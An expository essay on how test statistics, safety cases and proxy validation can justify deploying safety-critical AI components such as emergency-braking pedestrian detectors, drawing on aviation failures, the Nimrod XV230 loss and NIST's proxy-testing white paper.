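# When Evidence from Earlier Systems Can Justify Deploying a New Safety-Critical AI System

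## Verification, validation and the limits of testing

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls and reactor shutdown systems. A growing number of these systems contain components that engineers have trained on data instead of programming by hand. Before such a system enters service, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough. For many systems, an adequate test would take far too long or would itself endanger people, so developers and regulators rely on what they know about earlier or similar systems. How much they must rely on that knowledge depends on how much they can learn from testing, and they can work that out fairly exactly.

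Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted a standard for it in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, new cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. Manufacturers originally had until September 2029 to comply. In late November 2026 NHTSA proposed giving them two more years because, its administrator said, the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

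Verification establishes whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation establishes whether it does what people need it to do where they will use it. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment. In 1984, Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" A manufacturer can verify a car's braking system by driving at a dummy car on a test track at 62 miles per hour. Validation has to cover a child running out between parked vans in the rain, even if the requirements don't mention that case.

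A system can pass verification and still fail validation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) collects aircraft accidents of this kind. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software had correctly followed a requirement to deploy the ground spoilers and thrust reversers only once both main landing gear struts registered weight. That requirement delayed the braking and so contributed to the accident. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software also followed its requirements when it pushed the nose fully down after a sensor had failed.

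### Hazards, operational profiles and failure on demand

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in unlucky circumstances. Emergency braking has at least two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a real obstacle, or it may brake hard for no reason while another car follows close behind. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the second hazard in 2022, covering 695,000 Tesla vehicles, and closed it in July 2026. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed it because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. Reducing the first hazard tends to increase the second, because a more sensitive detector will usually miss fewer pedestrians but brake for more shadows.

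Unwanted braking and missed braking also need different measures. Unwanted braking can happen at any moment, so engineers count it per hour or per mile. Missed braking can happen only when there is something to brake for. Each such occasion is called a demand, and engineers usually measure missed braking by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its operational profile. The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation or demand occurs in real use.

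A system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) therefore depends on the setting as well as the system. Suppose a braking system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. Its pfd is about 0.0011 where 10% of demands come at night, and about 0.0041, nearly four times as high, where 40% do.

### Why learned components are harder to verify

Ordinary software is already harder to assess than a mechanical part. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes this to software's discontinuous behavior. An engineer can overload a beam and infer that it will hold under a normal load. Software has no equivalent test, because a small change in input can completely change a program's output, and failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events.

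A learned component has this difficulty and adds to it. Its specification is incomplete because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Developers supply labelled images instead, so a reviewer cannot check the code against the requirement to detect pedestrians. The component's behaviour comes from these images, because training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters together until the outputs fit the labels. If the images include few people in wheelchairs, reading the code will not reveal the gap.

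Reviewers also have no short list of design faults to inspect in a trained detector. In hand-written code, a reviewer may find the line that confuses miles with kilometres, correct it, and work out what else it affected. When a trained detector misses a pedestrian, the error can seldom be traced to one parameter. The usual remedy is more training, which can also change how the detector handles other images. Mathematical proof is difficult too, because there is no formal description of "pedestrian", and a proof, as Littlewood and Strigini observe, concerns a formal description of the product and its environment. Developers therefore have to rely more on testing.

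### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose the braking system meets n demands in a test and handles all of them. If its true pfd were p, it would handle any one demand with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants n large enough that a system with a pfd of p or worse would rarely get through. If "rarely" means one time in twenty, the condition is

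(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Having 95% confidence in a failure probability below p means that a system with a failure probability of p or higher would have failed the test at least 19 times in 20. This differs from a 95% chance that the system's failure probability is below p, which also depends on what one believed before the test. For 99% confidence, n is about 4.6/p. The same rule works for failure rates per hour or per mile.

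| Claim | Failure-free test, 95% confidence | Failure-free test, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| Below 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| Below 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| Below 1 failure in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

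The testing in the first row is feasible. The exact formula gives 2,995 demands, which a manufacturer staging fifty approaches a day would finish in two months. Even a thousand copies of a system running day and night would need 342 years to complete the testing in the last row. All these figures assume that no failures occur during testing. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7/p runs instead of 3/p.

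### What the calculation takes for granted

The test demands must represent real use. If the braking system above, which misses one pedestrian in 100 at night, is tested only by day, it has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 demands without a failure. The tester would then claim a pfd below one in a thousand, although the system does ten times worse than that on dark roads. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) requires the mix of inputs in future use to be identical to the mix in the record, not merely similar. It also describes a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite positioning in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Tests run only in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

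The runs must also be independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Daniels and Tudor think software seldom meets this condition. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. The program works perfectly 65,535 times, which makes the tester very confident, and then it fails. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these runs were never independent trials, so the formula did not apply. Ladkin prefers the example of a reactor shutdown device that resets all its memory after every command, so that each demand starts from the same state.

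The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that engineers may not just take a number from the table, but they disagree about how often an engineer can define a run that meets the conditions.

Emergency braking seems to meet those conditions only partly. An engineer can treat each approach to an obstacle as a single run, with everything the sensors recorded during it as the input. But a hundred approaches on one wet afternoon share the same road, light and dirty camera, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred approaches spread over a year.

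The system must also stay unchanged. After a software update or a repair, the count starts again unless the developer can show why the old runs still apply. The tester must also notice every failure, which is hard because some are hidden. If an alert driver brakes first, for example, nobody learns that the system would have missed the pedestrian.

### Ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of one failure in a billion hours for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. They calculate that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. The requirement looks reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems, but it is difficult to show that a system meets it.

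On their statistical model, an observer who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on another thousand, but to reach even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure.

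Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for a single failure is over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

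One shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini show diminishing returns from this approach in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain, and any repair may introduce a new fault.

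Another approach is to run three separately written programs and let them vote. If each fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program, given a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable programs, testing cannot establish independence either, because joint failures frequent enough to invalidate the reliability claim could easily go unobserved through a century of testing.

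Faster computers have helped more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, grant that engineers can now simulate very long tests cheaply. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. For example, a test with a billion simulated pedestrians is useful evidence about a braking system only to the extent that they resemble real ones.

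Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic about aviation. They report that in nearly thirty years, no airliner in passenger service was destroyed because software developed to the industry's standard failed to implement its requirements. This is impressive evidence that careful development works, but it leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong, and it accumulated after the aircraft had entered service. Littlewood and Strigini never denied that engineers might achieve ultra-high reliability, only that anyone could know it from testing beforehand.

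One response is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention UK nuclear guidelines that bar anyone from assuming a probability of failure on demand better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so separate protection has to supply the rest. If the requirement is not lowered, design analysis, the record of earlier products and experience in service must supplement testing. This other evidence may have to supply nearly all the confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed in those odds before the test began.

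Such a belief needs grounds, and a good record provides only limited ones. If a development method has succeeded on all ten of its products and nothing else is known about it, their formula puts the chance of success on the next product at 11 in 12. Even that figure assumes the new product is similar to the old ones in the ways that matter, and they knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity. A developer who relies on older evidence therefore has to argue that it is relevant as well as present it, usually in a safety case.

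## How a safety case connects evidence to a claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This wording follows a UK defence standard quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to show that it has met that goal. The reasoning is that operators know their own plant best and detailed rules tend to lag behind a fast-changing industry.

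The alternative to a safety case is a standard that lists the evidence a developer must produce. The NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* identifies the explicit argument as the main thing an assurance case, which is like a safety case but can cover any critical property, such as security, adds to such a list. This argument matters a good deal when the evidence comes from an earlier system. A developer who only has to hand over test results might submit results from an older braking system without having to explain why they apply to the new one.

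### Claims, steps and assumptions

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements on rural roads by day. The context specifies which car, camera and roads the claim covers. The top claim is too broad to test directly, so the authors divide it into sub-claims, such as that the detector rarely misses a pedestrian and that it rarely reports one who isn't there. They keep dividing until each sub-claim is narrow enough for a test result or an analysis to support it. Each division is an argument step, and the authors must explain why the sub-claims, if true, would establish the claim above them. Anything they assert without support is an assumption.

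A safety case can fail even when all its evidence is sound. For example, if the engineers tested only by day, their results don't justify a sub-claim that covers driving at any hour.

Engineers usually draw these parts as a diagram, in one of two notations. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins recount in *Safety Cases* that both notations grew out of 1990s research that built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, a claim is a "goal", an argument step is a "strategy" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Separate boxes hold the context, the assumptions and the justification for each strategy. One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in context of", so a reader can start at the top goal and follow the arrows down to the evidence. An engineer can also save a good diagram as a pattern, with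 blanks in curly brackets for the next system's details. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the notation of the London consultancy Adelard, has fewer kinds of box and stricter rules for joining them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe five permitted steps, called blocks: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, calculating or proving a value, attaching evidence directly, and replacing a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Each step has a side claim giving the reason it is valid.

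A safety case that uses evidence from an earlier system relies on the replacement step, which Bloomfield and colleagues call substitution. The safety case's author replaces the claim "the new detector rarely misses pedestrians" with "the old detector rarely misses pedestrians", and a side claim has to show that the two detectors are equivalent in that respect. The case depends on this side claim as much as on the old detector's test reports, though the reports may fill a hundred pages and the side claim a single line. Side claims are easy to leave out, and Bloomfield and colleagues often omit them from their outlines for brevity, but they note that a real case has to spell them out and justify them.

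### A small case for a pedestrian detector

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a six-stage method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a machine-learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency-braking demonstrator that runs only in a driving simulator. SMIRK's developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle, but its safety case is complete and public. Radar finds an object ahead of the car. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects images unlike those in the training data.

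The work begins by defining the scope of the top claim, which is that the detector meets its safety requirements in a defined setting. For SMIRK, that setting is a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues found the same two hazards as before, missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking. They judged that a driver can usually make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but cannot counteract unnecessary braking. An AMLAS case assumes that the hazard analysis behind its requirements is right, and the evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole vehicle.

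In the second stage, the developers turn the safety requirements into numerical targets for the trained model. SMIRK's detector must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres, and produce at most one false detection per thousand images.

The 7% miss rate applies to single images, so it is less alarming than it looks beside the failure probabilities in the previous section. At 70 km/h the car takes about 2.6 seconds to cover 50 metres, and the camera takes ten pictures a second, so the detector gets about 25 chances to spot a pedestrian. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in five given pictures in a row would be less than two in a million. They are not independent, because a coat that blends into the hedge in one picture will probably blend into it in the next. The detector therefore also needs a requirement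 for sequences of pictures. Borg and colleagues require that, in 99% of five-picture sequences, it miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant to the setting, cover the full range of conditions, be balanced between classes and be accurately labelled. Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and divided the figures among data sets for development, internal testing and final verification. The child and the road worker appear only in the verification set, so final verification tests whether the detector recognises kinds of people absent from its training.

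In the fourth stage, the developers train candidate models and select one. Several usually meet the requirements, so the developers must decide how many unnecessary stops they would accept to miss one fewer pedestrian. They record such decisions in a log. The fifth stage, verification, must be independent of development. Paterson and colleagues want the verification images to over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden object in fog and poor light.

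Deployment is the last stage. Fitting a model onto a vehicle's computer can mean storing its parameters at lower precision, which may make it less accurate, so engineers repeat the tests on the real hardware. They also monitor the model in service, and what they learn may send them back to the first stage. When developers applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found a hazard at the deployment stage that was missing from the original analysis. The software could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

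An older detector could contribute at every stage, each time with an extra claim attached.

| Stage | What an older detector could supply | Extra claim the case would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Its hazard list and accepted level of risk | That level was acceptable, and the new car adds no hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Numerical thresholds | The thresholds still leave the new car time to stop |
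| 3. Data | Labelled images | The images resemble what the new camera will record on the new roads |
| 4. Learning | Trained parameters as a starting point | Old and new scenes share the features that matter |
| 5. Verification | Test results | The new detector misses pedestrians no more often than the old one on the same demands |
| 6. Deployment | Its service record | The new hardware and operational profile match those behind the record |

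The published examples include several of these kinds of reuse. Borg and colleagues took the four-second threshold from an earlier pedestrian-detection system, then calculated SMIRK's braking distances at different speeds to confirm that the threshold still worked. In Paterson and colleagues' worked example, the developers of a road-sign detector for British roads reuse German images after removing signs that do not exist in Britain. Because the images came from a different camera, they also argue that the two cameras have comparable characteristics and the same resolution. They start training from the parameters of a detector built for an autonomous truck, arguing that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes.

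The truck argument is the weakest of these because it assumes a similarity that nobody has measured. It also does the least harm if it is wrong, because the finished detector still has to pass its own verification. Test results borrowed at the fifth stage, however, replace the verification that would have caught the error. When evidence is borrowed at a later stage, the safety case therefore depends more on the extra claim that this evidence applies to the new system.

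An older detector's failures are easier to reuse than its successes. Paterson and colleagues add images to the verification set that earlier systems are known to have failed on. If the new detector handles those images correctly, the developer has lost only a little testing time, whereas a pedestrian may be hurt if an old success fails to carry over.

### How much confidence a case deserves

A reviewer must judge how relevant and how strong each piece of evidence is. Evidence is relevant if it concerns this system in this setting, and strong if it would be unlikely if the claim were false. A long run of daytime tests can be strong evidence but nearly irrelevant to a claim about night driving. Evidence borrowed from an older system often has the same problem, because that system may have a very long record under somewhat different conditions.

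A reviewer can then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim false, from undercutting defeaters, which only remove the grounds for believing it. A logged case of the detector missing a child would be a rebutting defeater for SMIRK. The fact that every test pedestrian came from one simulator's catalogue is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the reason for thinking that the detector sees real people without suggesting that it misses them. The developer has to answer each defeater with new claims and evidence, narrow the top claim, or change the system. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim, and they held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

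Review helps for the same reason, provided that the reviewers are independent of the developers. Reviewers of SMIRK's requirements noticed that none obliged the detector to recognise pedestrians of every size and appearance, and the developers added requirements for both. But the reviewers came from the organisations that had built SMIRK, so they may have shared blind spots with its developers.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve methods for combining all this into one number. When they slightly altered the inventors' own examples, every method could produce implausible results, according to Rushby (2017). Rushby suspects that the methods treat a case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. If so, they would handle borrowed evidence particularly badly, because a large number of old test results would raise the score even if the side claim were missing.

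In Assurance 2.0, their stricter approach to building safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) reject any single measure of confidence. They assess how far the evidence and argument together justify belief in the claim, then the doubts raised against it, and finally the doubts that remain. An author can't offset an unanswered doubt, or "defeater", by adding favourable tests elsewhere. Two competent reviewers may still disagree about whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. Some of that disagreement starts with the safety requirements for learned components. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for these requirements as an open question.

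### Adapting safety cases to newer AI

SMIRK has one task and a setting that can be described in a sentence. Generative AI systems are much less clearly defined. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Evaluators may have no correct answers to compare its outputs against, and an outside supplier may update the model without notice, so that the safety case describes a version no longer in use.

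Lee and colleagues respond with a taxonomy and a reusable template. Claims may be assertions about the system, constraints on it, or statements about its capabilities, for example that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Arguments may be demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. The seven families of evidence include experiments, expert judgement, formal methods and field data. These categories overlap by design, and their main use is to make authors state the kind of reasoning they rely on.

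When developers have no correct answers to test a new system against, they often argue that it is no worse than whatever people used before. Lee and colleagues point out that this baseline, human or automated, often never had any formal certification. In that case, the comparison supports a claim that the new system is acceptably safe only if the safety case also includes evidence that the baseline was acceptable. Without that evidence, the developer has shown only that the risk has not grown.

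Habli, Hawkins and colleagues are more concerned that developers assure models in isolation from the systems and people around them. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) joins four arguments into one case. An ethics argument explains how the developers weighed safety against values such as privacy and fairness. A system argument covers the equipment and human oversight around the model. The other two arguments sit beneath these, one for models built for a single purpose, where AMLAS belongs, and one for general-purpose models. In their example, software recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. The clinical claim is that it will not needlessly recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. This depends on the technical claim that training penalised the model for doing so.

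This arrangement limits what a test result from another setting can support. Results from one hospital may show that the model recommends sensible doses, but not whether staff at another hospital, with different workloads and habits, would notice a bad recommendation.

### Confirmation bias and the loss of Nimrod XV230

Nancy Leveson of MIT, the best-known critic of safety cases, defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People writing such an argument tend to look for support and overlook contrary signs, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Leveson maintained that a required process avoids this problem because engineers follow fixed steps and do not select what to show the regulator. Another participant summarised a further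 worry of Leveson's, that regulators who read a case may adopt its writers' way of thinking when they ought to be challenging it. Ladkin asked why, in that case, the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, since any assessor sees mostly what the applicant provides, but a fixed list of required steps at least makes it easier to notice that something is missing.

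The loss of an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, shows what the critics fear. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that dated from the original design and later modifications. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

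The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). The review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Drawing up the case became a matter of paperwork, and the contractor, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the fatal hazard was among those nobody had properly dealt with, and that very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew the case existed.

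Suppose, as an invented figure, that the fleet had flown 300,000 hours over thirty years without such a fire. By the rule in the previous section, this would support a claim of less than one fire in 100,000 hours, at 95% confidence, if the aircraft and their use had stayed the same. But the aircraft were ageing, maintenance was getting harder, and the RAF was flying them more intensively over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. There had also been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which a count of lost aircraft leaves out. The belief that the next years would resemble the last thirty was shared but not written down, so it was not checked against these facts. If the safety case had included it as a sub-claim, each of them would have been an obvious defeater.

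Confirmation bias largely explains why the authors did not try harder, but it explains less well why others accepted the result. A reviewer who worked through the hazard list would have found much of it unfinished, but Haddon-Cave reports that the sign-off took place during a slide presentation.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, calling them invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving operators and maintainers a major part. Haddon-Cave also endorses advice from York that people writing a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and say where they are not, since no system is absolutely safe. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review*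 (2009). Involving maintainers is more promising than changing the name, which will not remove bias by itself, because maintainers would have known about leaks that a contractor working from design documents could miss.

### Whether safety cases work

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own practice. Reports from large projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. The three researchers accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism, but they reject the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development.

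The evidence against safety cases is no better. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* notes that this statement attracted particular attention. But industries have often adopted safety cases because of a disaster, so comparing accident rates would make safety cases look bad even if they helped. The rival approach, relying on standards, is also largely untested. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway find that aviation software has a good record but that little is known about whether its standards are the reason.

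Habli, Alexander and Hawkins think the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances. A controlled trial is unlikely, because few managers would pay to assure the same system twice by different methods. Habli and his colleagues propose starting by observing what engineers do when they write a safety case, including whether writing it helps them understand their system better.

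## Proxy validation and the argument it needs

Drawing a safety case in GSN or CAE shows an engineer where to put the claim that an old system is equivalent to a new one, but not whether the claim is true. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Penn State University have proposed a procedure for checking such claims. It is a form of proxy validation, which uses test results from one system (the source system) to support a claim about another (the target system) that nobody can fully test.

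Proxy validation grew out of two papers from 2022. In *Proxy Verification and Validation For Critical Autonomous and AI Systems*, Laplante, Kassab and DeFranco (2022) point out that engineers cannot test a spacecraft in every operating mode before launch, or overheat a working nuclear plant to see how its software responds. They suggest testing something similar instead, such as a robot vacuum in place of "some aspects of an autonomous vehicle". *A Taxonomy of Critical AI System Characteristics for Use in Proxy System Testing* (2022), by the same three researchers, sets out a scheme for matching critical systems to harmless ones. In *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) combined the two papers into a five-phase process, which NIST published as a white paper.

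The white paper contains two different ideas. In the summary, Laplante and colleagues suggest that developers could reuse old test results from similar AI systems to assess new AI software. In the rest of the paper, they describe running new tests on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous system. NIST (2024) explained in its announcement of the paper that testers can then "impute" the stand-in's results to the critical system.

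A car maker that reuses old results might rely on the record of last year's braking system, which was as capable of killing someone as the new one. That record may be long, but the maker can't add situations that never came up. A maker that tests a stand-in can choose the situations, including a child running out in front of it. But a stand-in is usually harmless because it is lighter, slower or weaker than the real system, and these differences can also change how it behaves. Both methods depend on the two systems being similar, and Laplante and colleagues consider the ability to measure similarity the key to success.

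### The five phases

The process starts with a risk assessment. Laplante and colleagues treat a system as critical if it belongs to one of the 16 infrastructure sectors listed by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These include dams and nuclear reactors, but also retail and gaming, so each sector may need finer categories. In healthcare, for example, they distinguish software that assists a doctor from software that acts autonomously, and count the latter as critical.

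In the second phase, engineers look for proxies by describing each system along five dimensions:

- Physical operational environment: land, air, space, underwater or cyberspace.
- Application purpose: what the AI is for, such as planning or computer vision, and how autonomous it is.
- Operational characteristics: whether the system moves, which missions it performs, and how bad the financial, social and human consequences of failure would be.
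- Development algorithms: which algorithms the system uses, how it learns, and whether the training data are equivalent.
- Development techniques: programming languages, development tools and software processes.

In the third phase, engineers test whether the match is real by running ordinary scenarios on each proxy and on the critical system and comparing the results. If the systems behave alike, the engineers write misuse cases for each proxy in the fourth phase. A misuse case here is anything that can go wrong, from a broken sensor to a hacker, and the engineers sort these cases by how much harm they could do. In the fifth phase, they run the misuse cases on the proxies. Laplante and colleagues describe this last phase in a single sentence, although it produces all the evidence about dangerous situations.

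### A robot vacuum in place of a car

The white paper's worked example is the obstacle-avoidance software of an autonomous vehicle. Laplante and colleagues propose a series of machines of increasing criticality, from a robot vacuum through a robot weed killer and a robot lawn mower to the vehicle itself. They fill in the taxonomy for all but the mower.

| Characteristic | Autonomous vehicle | Robot weed killer | Robot vacuum |
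|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Land | Land | Land |
| Purpose | Reasoning, learning, planning, services | Same | Same |
| Moves (0 = no, 1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missions (navigate, find a target, attack it, gather, deliver; 1 = yes) | 11111 | 11111 | 11111 |
| Financial consequences (0–9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social consequences (0–9) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Human risk (0–9) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Algorithm | "KMP" | "KMP" | "KMP" |
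| Development technique | Java | Java | Java |

The vacuum matches the car on eight of the nine entries. The exception, social consequences, has no bearing on how either machine avoids obstacles. Some of the codes are hard to believe. According to them, all three machines attack targets and deliver things, and a failure of the autonomous vehicle has no financial consequences. The vacuum gets the highest possible score for human risk, the same as the car. If that score were right, the vacuum would be no safer to test than the car, and there would be no reason to use the vacuum as a stand-in.

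The taxonomy mixes two kinds of characteristic, so more careful scoring would not remove the problem. A good stand-in should resemble the target in how it detects and avoids obstacles, but do less harm in a collision. Adding up matches across all nine entries would penalise it for doing less harm.

The table also omits much of what determines whether a machine stops in time, including speed, weight, stopping distance and type of sensor. Many robot vacuums detect furniture by bumping into it, which is fine for a vacuum but not for a machine that must stop before contact. The 2022 proposal mentioned operational profiles and user characteristics as things to match, but neither is among the five dimensions. The shared algorithm is also unclear, since the white paper does not spell out "KMP" and the best-known algorithm with those initials, Knuth–Morris–Pratt, searches for a phrase in a text.

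In one of the weed killer's misuse cases, the camera fails, and the machine follows its learned route to the garden and sprays poison on a vegetable, an animal or a person. A car has no poison to spray, so that outcome doesn't carry over. But suppose the weed killer and the car use the same code to handle a missing camera image. If the weed killer keeps going without an image in a test, the car's engineers have a good reason to inspect that code. If it stops, they have learned much less, because a car at 70 km/h travels a long way before it can stop and may need to steer while braking.

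### What the process leaves out

Laplante and colleagues never specify how similar two systems must be. The abstract of the taxonomy paper mentions a weighting system, but the white paper gives no weights or threshold and describes the fineness of the 0–9 scales as arbitrary. An engineer could therefore follow all five phases and still have no basis for rejecting a proxy.

The comparison in the third phase doesn't establish that the proxy is valid either. Engineers can run only fairly safe scenarios on the car, and they used a proxy because they couldn't run the dangerous ones. If the vacuum and the car behave alike in 300 ordinary encounters, the rule from the first section supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that they differ in fewer than 1% of ordinary encounters. It doesn't show that they would also behave alike with a broken sensor on a wet road, and the proxy's results have to carry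 over to conditions like these.

The white paper also has no rule for converting a proxy's results into confidence about the target. A simple calculation shows why it needs one. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the vacuum and the car are equally reliable at avoiding obstacles. If they are not, the engineer sees a 50% chance that the car meets its safety requirement. Even if tests proved that the vacuum met the same requirement, the engineer's confidence in the car would be at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, provided that the vacuum's results did not change the 80%. To be more confident, the engineer needs evidence about whether the two are equally reliable, or about the car directly.

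Laplante and colleagues also report no experiment, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether proxies chosen this way predict anything. NIST's publication record lists no supplementary data and no later version. They present the taxonomy as a starting point and the whole process as a supplement to other testing. They acknowledge that a proxy will probably not cover everything about the critical system. They also acknowledge that equivalent training data may be impossible to obtain, which is a serious limitation for a learned component.

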